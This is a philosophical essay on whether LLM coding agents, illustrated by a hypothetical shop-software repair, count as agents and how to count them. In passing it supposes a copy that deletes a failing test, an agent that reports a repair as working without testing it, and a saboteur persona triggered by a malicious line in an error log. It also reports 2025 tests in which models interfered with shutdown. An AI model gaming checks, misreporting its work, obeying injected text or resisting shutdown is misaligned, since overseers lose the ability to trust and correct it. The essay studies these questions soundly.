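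This also bears on whether the loop and the notes are parts of the agent. Suppose the text grows too long for the model, so the loop starts a fresh instance and gives it only the notes. The new instance has far less information than the one in Texas had, and Birch's comparison with the doctors now fits quite well. Two agents have worked on the repair if the agent is the instance, but only one if it is the whole system. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use "agency" for a process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. On this usage, the whole system is plausibly what repairs the program, since the instance can't open a file or run a test without the loop. The instance might also be an agent that acts only by producing text.

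Congdon doubts that threads last longer than a token. He notes that many models send different tokens through different sets of weights, and that two separate models could in principle take turns producing tokens. He expects the result to be coherent, though he hasn't tried it, and concludes that any continuity we see between tokens may be our own invention. Beckmann and Butlin reply that even when the weights vary by token, every token still goes through the same attention layers, which link the passes. The case of two alternating models seems to support Chalmers. If two models that shared only the text could finish the repair between them, the text would connect their steps, and passing on the text is what makes a thread.

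Shanahan thinks that context sometimes settles what a chatbot's "I" refers to, and that sometimes we should accept the ambiguity. When a chatbot tells a user that their interaction will help it to improve, "I" can't refer to the present conversation, because any retraining would come later. But if the user complains about something it said in another window, it can reasonably deny having said it, and then "I" refers only to this conversation. Shanahan's view seems right about the word. People also say "I'm parked round the corner" when they mean that their car is. But the view is less help to a company that finds the repair has gone wrong and has to decide what to shut down.

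### The careful programmer

Some researchers regard a language model as a simulator that can play an endless range of characters. Birch compares the companion people think they are talking to with Frodo Baggins, Tolkien's hobbit. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that the system, unlike Frodo, can respond to what we say. This shows that something real is responding, but it could be the instance, playing the character of the careful programmer.

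Beckmann and Butlin present evidence that a character can correspond to a measurable internal state. In a study they describe, researchers had three models play 275 roles and averaged each model's internal activity for each role. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. In all three, the main dimension ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the usual helpful assistant, to roles like ghost and demon.

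Beckmann and Butlin then took a conversation in which a model had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. They altered only the cached vectors for the model's own earlier words, shifting them by about 15 per cent along this dimension, and asked each version ten times who it was. The original always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered version always called itself a "language model". This was a small test on one conversation, but it suggests that the character isn't only in the reader's imagination, since changing a physical record of it changed what the system did next.

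Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways in which minds might follow characters. In one of them, a mind is a stretch of a single instance during which one character is active. If a malicious line hidden in an error log turned the careful programmer into a saboteur in the middle of the repair, a new agent would have taken over. The usual objection cites Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but we generally think he was the same man before and after the accident. The saboteur would also inherit everything the programmer had stored, which Beckmann and Butlin count as a real problem for the view. In another small experiment, they found that the internal state marking the character seems to lapse while the model processes the user's words. It is simpler to say that one agent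 changed character during the repair.

The other proposal is that a mind is the machinery in a running model that produces a given character, wherever that character appears. The careful programmer in this repair would then be the same agent as the careful programmer in a thousand other jobs, which may be roughly what people mean when they say that Claude fixed their program. But the instances doing these jobs have no information about one another's work, and one could delete a file while the others warned against it.

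### Copies and branches

Suppose that after the twentieth command the company copies the text, the notes and the shop's software to a third server and lets both repairs continue. The samplers pick different tokens, so one instance corrects the discount code and the other deletes the failing test. Both continue the original equally well, but they can't both be identical to it, because then they would be identical to each other, and only one deleted a test. If changing servers didn't matter before, we have no reason to favour the copy that stayed in Texas.

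One answer is that the original agent ended at the split and two new ones began. David Lewis, writing about people in 1976, argued instead that there were two all along and that they shared their early history, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Derek Parfit thought that what matters is overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, whatever causes them. Both copies are connected to the original in this way, so on his view it matters little which of them is the original.

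Biehl defines an entity as a pattern, which fits Lewis's answer because the shared stretch followed by either branch is a pattern. But the shared stretch with both branches is a pattern too, and so is each branch alone. Biehl's measure of integration allows entities to overlap, so it might accept several of these. Allowing overlap removes the contradiction, but it doesn't necessarily settle how many entities there are. Someone can know every event in both servers and still have to choose which patterns to count.

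A similar choice arises if the copies never diverge. If the samplers always picked the most probable token and both copies got the same test results, their texts would be identical, apart from any effects of rounding. Biehl's patterns specify places as well as values, so a copy in Texas and a copy elsewhere would be different patterns. Someone who identified the agent with the sequence of computations, wherever it ran, would count only one agent.

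Some questions about copies can be settled by experiment rather than by choice. Engineers can restart this repair from the twentieth command as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person. If 90 out of 100 copies deleted the test, the tendency to delete it was already there before the split. If only one did, the deletion depended much more on the sampler. Knowing this is probably more useful to the company than knowing which copy is the original.

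Copies can also merge. Shanahan notes that anyone can edit, copy and merge transcripts and continue the result with a different model, which nobody could do to a human self. The company could combine the two sets of notes, shut down both instances and start a third from the combined file. Lewis's two roads would then join again, and the third instance would have an equal claim to be either of its predecessors.

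### Several instances with one memory

The company might instead run three instances at once, one to search the error logs, one to edit the code and one to run tests, all sharing a notes file. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would count the agents here by coherent sets of goals, not by physical continuity. They want the law to be able to deter AI agents from causing harm, and for that the law has to penalise whatever has the goals.

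They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Punishing Anna won't deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about Anna, so the law must treat them as two. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing only one won't deter them, and the law must treat them as one. By this standard, the three instances are one agent if each tends to do whatever gets the shop's program working, no matter which of them succeeds, and three if each tries to get its own change accepted at the expense of the others. Sharing the notes doesn't make them one agent, because rivals could use the same file.

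This standard is difficult to apply because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. They also cite tests from 2025 in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when the prompt included a statement that the machine held the only copy of them. They think this suggests that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. The evidence is thin because the added text also included a statement that the model would never run again, which might have had the same effect on a model that had never had any copies.

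The count could also be four, if each instance is an agent and so is the group. Chai and Railton say that an organised group can consist of agents and also be an agent itself. Whether the three instances form such a group is partly an experimental question, like the one Jørgensen and colleagues asked about countries. An experimenter could change the task for one instance, or tell it that the shop now wants a different discount, and see whether a model that treats all three as a single agent predicts what they do next. If it does, the group is a real pattern, even if each instance is also a real pattern.

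Arbel and colleagues don't expect anyone to settle such counts case by case, so they propose a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AI systems. The company could hold money and computing power, and could lose them in a lawsuit. The systems running it would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, and companies whose systems chose badly would tend to run out of resources. If the three instances ran such a company, a court could fine it for the deleted test without first deciding how many agents were involved.

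## What each definition says of AI agents

Counting the agents in the software repair assumes that there was at least one. Take the most inclusive candidate, the running instance of the model together with its tool loop and notes. It found the fault, edited the discount code and stopped when the shop charged the right prices. Whether it did these things, or they merely happened in it, depends on what an agent is:

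| To be an agent is to | Repair system | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| cause events as a persisting thing, not through other events | no | events in the chips account for every command |
| have desires and beliefs that cause one's movements in the right way | undecided | researchers can read something like beliefs inside a model, but haven't shown that these cause its moves |
| be a pattern whose next state its surroundings leave open | usually yes | whether the notes and random numbers are inside the boundary |
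| be best described as pursuing a goal | yes | the goal helps to predict the commands |
| adapt when one's actions have different consequences | yes within a repair, less clearly between repairs | what counts as a round |
| respond by a rule that one's own activity changes (a necessary condition only) | probably no | whether the text is memory or part of the rule |
| maintain oneself through one's actions | no | nothing in the system depends on the repair succeeding |

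### Where the next word comes from

At the start of a command, the model might give the word "open" a probability of 0.7, "run" 0.2 and "search" 0.1. The sampler then takes a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.7 yields "open", one from 0.7 to 0.9 yields "run", and a higher one yields "search". Most software gets such numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed formula that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence with no obvious pattern. If the seed leads to 0.83 at this point, the command will start with "run" every time anyone repeats the calculation with the same weights, text and seed.

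The arithmetic must also be the same. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can matter. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A chip may add a model's numbers in a different order when it is also handling other customers' requests, and a tiny difference can occasionally change which word is produced. But the order of the additions also has a physical cause. Once the weights, input, seed and arithmetic are all fixed, only one output is possible.

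Agent causation is therefore not needed to explain what the system does. Chisholm needed at least one event that no other event caused, and he could hope to find it in the brain because nobody has traced every event in a working one. In the repair, engineers could log every number and recompute each command from the numbers before it. Claiming that the system, as a persisting thing, also caused the command would add a second sufficient cause to one that already explained it fully.

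The company could replace the formula with a circuit that measures electrical noise. If the noise is truly random, past events don't determine whether the command will start with "open" or "run". But over a thousand repairs, "open" still comes up about 70 per cent of the time at this point, and the system finds as many faults and makes as many mistakes as before. An observer would therefore have no reason to call it more of an agent.

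Replacing the formula with the circuit is awkward for Steward, and for Potter and Mitchell, who also require some indeterminacy. On Steward's view, the system can't be an agent while it uses the formula, however well it works. With the circuit, that objection disappears. She can reply that the noise, not the system, settles which word comes next, so neither version is an agent. That seems right, but then indeterminacy has contributed nothing to the system's agency. If the system deletes a failing test because a number fell in a band two hundredths wide, the band's width depends on the model and its text, but the number is unrelated to both.

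In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier starts from Steward's idea that things can be "up to" an agent. She wants a narrower notion of agency than that of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who calls language models agents without intelligence. Floridi and J. W. Sanders define an agent as anything that initiates a change in its surroundings, and they accept that this includes earthquakes. Van Lier borrows the phrase "indeterminate determinability" from Edmund Husserl to say that an agent follows stable patterns, which come from its nature, history and surroundings, but can always depart from them.

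A language model seems to fit van Lier's definition, since it calculates stable probabilities and then picks a word partly by chance. Van Lier leaves the question open. She asks, among other things, whether training counts as a personal history, whether a model can choose not to respond, and whether it can settle anything without a prompt.

Two of these doubts are easy to resolve for the repair system, perhaps too easy. A model can decline to answer by immediately producing the marker that ends its turn, and the company can set the loop to start at midnight and look for wrong prices. But a heating timer also starts by itself. Chance is no better as a sign of agency. If the company sets the sampler to always take the most probable word, the system never departs from the pattern set by its weights and text, yet it may repair the shop just as well. Genuine randomness shouldn't matter to van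 Lier anyway, because her claims are only about whether things appear to be up to a system, not whether they truly are.

Biehl and Polani don't require real chance either, but on their definition it matters where the random numbers are, as it did for the robot that turned left or right according to a random bit. Consider the instance alone, and let the tool loop, which stores the whole text, belong to its surroundings. The weights are the same in every history, so they can count as part of the rule. If the generator is inside the instance, the uncertainty about the next word is

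0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 1.16 bits

and the instance acts. If the loop already holds the next number, the instance doesn't act, although it produces exactly the same words.

The result is more sensible for the system as a whole, because the system includes its notes. In two possible repairs, the shop's program might be the same at some point, although the system has noted in one that the discount is wrong and in the other that the rounding is wrong. It then opens a different file in each repair, so it acts in both, even if the sampler never uses chance. This is a weak kind of agency that erasable paper also has.

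### Reading beliefs inside a model

On Davidson's theory, the edit to the discount code is an action only if the system wants the right prices and believes that the edit will produce them, and if this desire and belief cause the edit in the right way. On one promising account, a movement is caused in the right way if it depends closely on the intention. Nobody can rerun the climber's fall with a slightly different intention, but engineers can run a similar test on the repair. They can restore the text and seed as they were before the twentieth command, change only the note, from "discount counted twice" to "tax counted twice", and see whether the next command opens the tax code.

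If the commands kept matching the notes through many such changes, they would clearly depend on the notes. That wouldn't show that the system believed its notes, because a printer's output also depends closely on the file it receives. Davidson's theory requires states that represent the world and combine with a goal to produce a movement.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a search for such states in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model text grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, showing walls, the model's position and a goal square, and asked it to move to the goal one square at a time. They recorded the model's internal activity before it began to reason in writing, and trained a small separate network, called a probe, to work out from that activity what each square contained.

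The probe was right about roughly 70 per cent of squares. It located the model and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but was much worse at locating walls. A simpler probe, which could only add up the recorded values with fixed weights, was right about 39 per cent of squares on the 11 by 11 grids. Any map the model has is therefore coarse and stored in a complicated form.

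The model's mistakes are the most interesting evidence. Someone who turns left because she thinks the station is on the left is still trying to reach the station, and we can infer from her mistake what she believes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been best moves if the decoded map had been accurate. The figure was as high as 88 per cent in some kinds of grid and 37 per cent in the most maze-like.

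Some of these matches must be due to chance, since there are only four moves and often more than one is best. About 82.5 per cent of all the model's moves were best on the decoded map, slightly fewer than the 87 per cent or so that were best on the real grid. The researchers think the difference arose because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several possible squares, the map fitted the moves better than the grid did, although this presumably also gave each move more ways to count as correct.

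A second probe tested for plans by predicting the model's next ten moves from its activity, all at once so that it couldn't use earlier moves to guess later ones. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. During the reasoning, the map became harder to decode from the activity, while the next move became easier. A follower of Bratman might see an intention forming, though there is only a weak trace of a plan beyond the next few moves.

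Davidson's theory requires that the map cause the moves, and none of this shows that it does. To test for this, the researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a run in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activity at the tokens where they had read the map did not change the moves when they did it in only one layer, or stage of the calculation. The moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the one just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so the result confirms that the grid affects the moves but does not show that a belief about the grid causes them. The researchers call these tests preliminary.

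*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) summarises a May 2026 symposium at which the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. In her view, they are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in language, and their resemblance to agents is no evidence that they share the capacities behind agency. Her warning is sound for a model's output taken alone, since a system trained on what programmers write will produce "I'll check the discount code first" whether or not it intends to check. But "statistical system" describes how the model got its weights and leaves open what kinds of state those weights produce, which the probes are meant to investigate.

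Jeff Sebo, another philosopher at the symposium, distinguishes three kinds of agency. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour and adaptation. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency also requires the ability to reflect on these and revise them for reasons. A failure to find beliefs in the repair system would count against its having intentional or rational agency, but not minimal agency.

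### How much the goal predicts

Dennett's test is easier to pass. An observer who assumes the system is trying to make the shop charge the right prices can predict that it will look for the fault before editing anything, test the program afterwards, and try again if the test fails. Suppose knowing the goal narrows the plausible commands at each step from a thousand to ten. Each command then takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, fewer bits to specify. Over forty commands this saves about 266 bits, while stating the goal takes one short sentence.

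A sceptic might instead describe the system as a device that writes whatever a competent programmer would write next. But to predict anything from that description, the observer has to work out what a competent programmer would do to correct the prices, so the device description contains the agent description, much as one of Orseau and colleagues' device programs contained an interpreter for agents.

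The test gives no indication of how hard the system tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them any number of times, with an error of around 10 per cent each time. In a separate task, Everitt and colleagues asked it only to estimate the height of a block. They used its errors on that task to simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower by a model that measured just as well and always chose the two blocks with the highest estimated heights.

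For example, two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model measures well enough to average 17 but its towers average 16.5, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures poorly can therefore still score 1 if its towers are, on average, as tall as its skill allows.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks and 30 random starts per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but seemed to fall a little short on the tower and on a longer task that combined measuring, planning and building. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements,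 and continued without taking them. With the same weakness, the repair system might test one purchase, note that it should test more, and report that the shop was working without doing so.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on the four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each of them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model is less goal-directed in general. Its developers may also have trained it to give short answers and finish quickly, goals that conflict with measuring carefully.

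All eight models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The measure can also be applied only after someone has picked a system and a goal. A thermostat presumably uses all of its limited abilities and would score 1, so a high score doesn't make something an agent. The measure does help in choosing the best description of a system already under study. If a model regularly stops early, "wants to finish the job" may predict its commands better than "wants the right prices".

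### Fixed weights, changing commands

Training changes a model's weights in response to the results of its actions, but the weights stay fixed during a repair. Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a learned policy as an agent once training is over, so the repair system seems to be in the same position as a thermostat considered without its designers.

But its commands do adapt. Suppose someone secretly alters the "save" command so that it writes to a spare copy of the shop's program. The system saves its correction, makes a test purchase and finds the price still wrong. It checks the live program, finds it unchanged, and starts saving its work another way. A thermostat connected to a heater that cools the room never adjusts like this. The system has adapted to a change in the consequences of its actions, and the whole adjustment took place in its text and cache.

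Whether the system's policy has changed depends on what counts as a round, and two natural choices give opposite answers if the system keeps no notes between repairs. If each command is a round, the altered "save" persists from one round to the next and the system changes how it saves in response, so it is an agent. If each repair is a round, and the system begins every repair with the same weights and no notes, it will make the same mistake and the same discovery every time. The rule that leads from its text to its commands never changes, so it isn't an agent. If it kept its notes between repairs, it would be an agent on this choice too, because it could begin the next repair by reading "save by the other route".

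The shorter round seems better for deciding who acts. A woman with severe amnesia might have to work out again every morning how to take her bicycle brakes apart. If she mends them, she has acted, even if she has forgotten it by the evening. A fixed underlying rule can't disqualify the repair system either, since people may also learn by rules they inherited and can't change.

A small test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows this kind of adaptation with fixed weights. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17 per cent of runs. Its performance in the ordinary grids didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored them, so it wasn't simply favouring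 certain directions.

The adaptation was incomplete. Without the door, three quarters of the model's wrong moves were towards the useless key. In other grids, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. The researchers suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions didn't fully override this. If so, its weights are still adapted to one set of consequences, while the text requires adapting to another. As with MacDermott and colleagues' mouse that sees the cheese, one could still say that the model follows a single fixed policy and that the door is just something it observes.

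The same choice arises with the three classes of Kagan and colleagues, who don't classify language models themselves. There are two ways to write down how the repair system responds:

command = *T*(whole text), where *T* never changes

command = *T*ₜ(latest result), where *T*ₜ depends on the earlier text

In the first case, the text is a memory and the system belongs to Class II. In the second, the system's own earlier commands have changed its rule, so it belongs to Class III and meets their necessary condition for agency.

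Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary memristor in Class II despite its changing internal state, which favours the first reading. A model's weights correspond to the memristor's fixed parameters, and its text and cache correspond to the changing state. Yet they also list recurrent neural networks, which pass an internal state from each step to the next, under Class III. Once trained, such a network follows a fixed law as the memristor does, so it should also be in Class II, unless they mean networks that are still learning. If the company kept retraining its model on the results of the model's repairs, the system that included the retraining would be in Class III on either reading. The woman with amnesia suggests that something can act without meeting the requirement for Class III.

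Fixed weights also don't prevent a system from representing what its actions will lead to. By Richens and colleagues' theorem, the repair system must have learned to predict its environment if it can achieve enough different goals, but nobody has shown that it can achieve enough for the theorem to apply. Training could still have stored in the weights much of the knowledge the system used when it saved its work another way. The decoded maps are only indirect evidence for this, because they show where things are in a grid the model has just read, but not what would happen after each move.

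### Goals of its own

If the repair fails, the shop loses money, but the system doesn't starve as a bacterium would without sugar. Its weights and notes remain intact when the loop stops, and its electricity comes from a power station that doesn't depend on them. The system does change how it interacts with its surroundings, for instance by installing a new testing tool, so it seems to satisfy one of Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions. But it doesn't maintain itself as an individual, and the company sets the norm by which the repair succeeds or fails.

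At the symposium that Facal summarises, Barandiaran suggested that we might understand present AI systems as intelligence without agency. Floridi describes the same technology as agency without intelligence. They disagree largely because they define "agency" differently. Floridi requires little more than an effect on the surroundings, whereas Barandiaran requires that outcomes matter to the agent.

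A similar shift explains a more surprising disagreement. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) start partly from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, but use four of their own: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. They conclude that systems built on large models arguably satisfy all four. They have no separate condition for individuality, and they take normativity to mean that specific goals guide the system's behaviour, wherever those goals come from. A thermostat that someone has set to 20 degrees has a norm in that sense. Wissuchek and Zschech say they are judging how systems function and behave, without requiring mental representations, so their conclusion is closer to Dennett's than to Barandiaran's.

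Several speakers at the symposium objected that people assign AI systems their goals. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre held that agency in the philosophical sense involves pursuing one's own ends. Marion Korosec-Serfaty drew on Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have an internal source of purpose, and artefacts, which get their purposes from their makers. Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, since biology and upbringing shape people too.

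Each side is partly right, as the example of a plumber shows. The customer decides that the tap should stop dripping, but the plumber mends it, so someone can act on a goal that another person assigned. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls such cases delegated agency and gives the example of a coding agent that completes a task for a developer. But the plumber could also refuse the job, and she has her own reasons for taking it, such as needing the money. Nothing in the repair system corresponds to that need, which may be why it seems natural to say that the system repaired the shop but odd to say that it had anything to gain.

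The company could bring the system close to Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition by letting it charge for repairs and pay for its own servers out of the proceeds. Repairs would bring in money, which would buy the computing time needed for more repairs. If the repairs stopped, the money would run out and the servers would shut down, so each process would depend on another and run down without it. The system's actions would also help to keep these processes going. The model inside would still have the same weights and the same way of finding faults.

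The definition doesn't require that a stop be final, so a bankrupt system's stop can count even though anyone with a copy of the files could start the system again. Nobody can restart a starved bacterium, but some living things do resume after stopping. Doctors freeze human embryos for years, and the embryos' processes resume after thawing.
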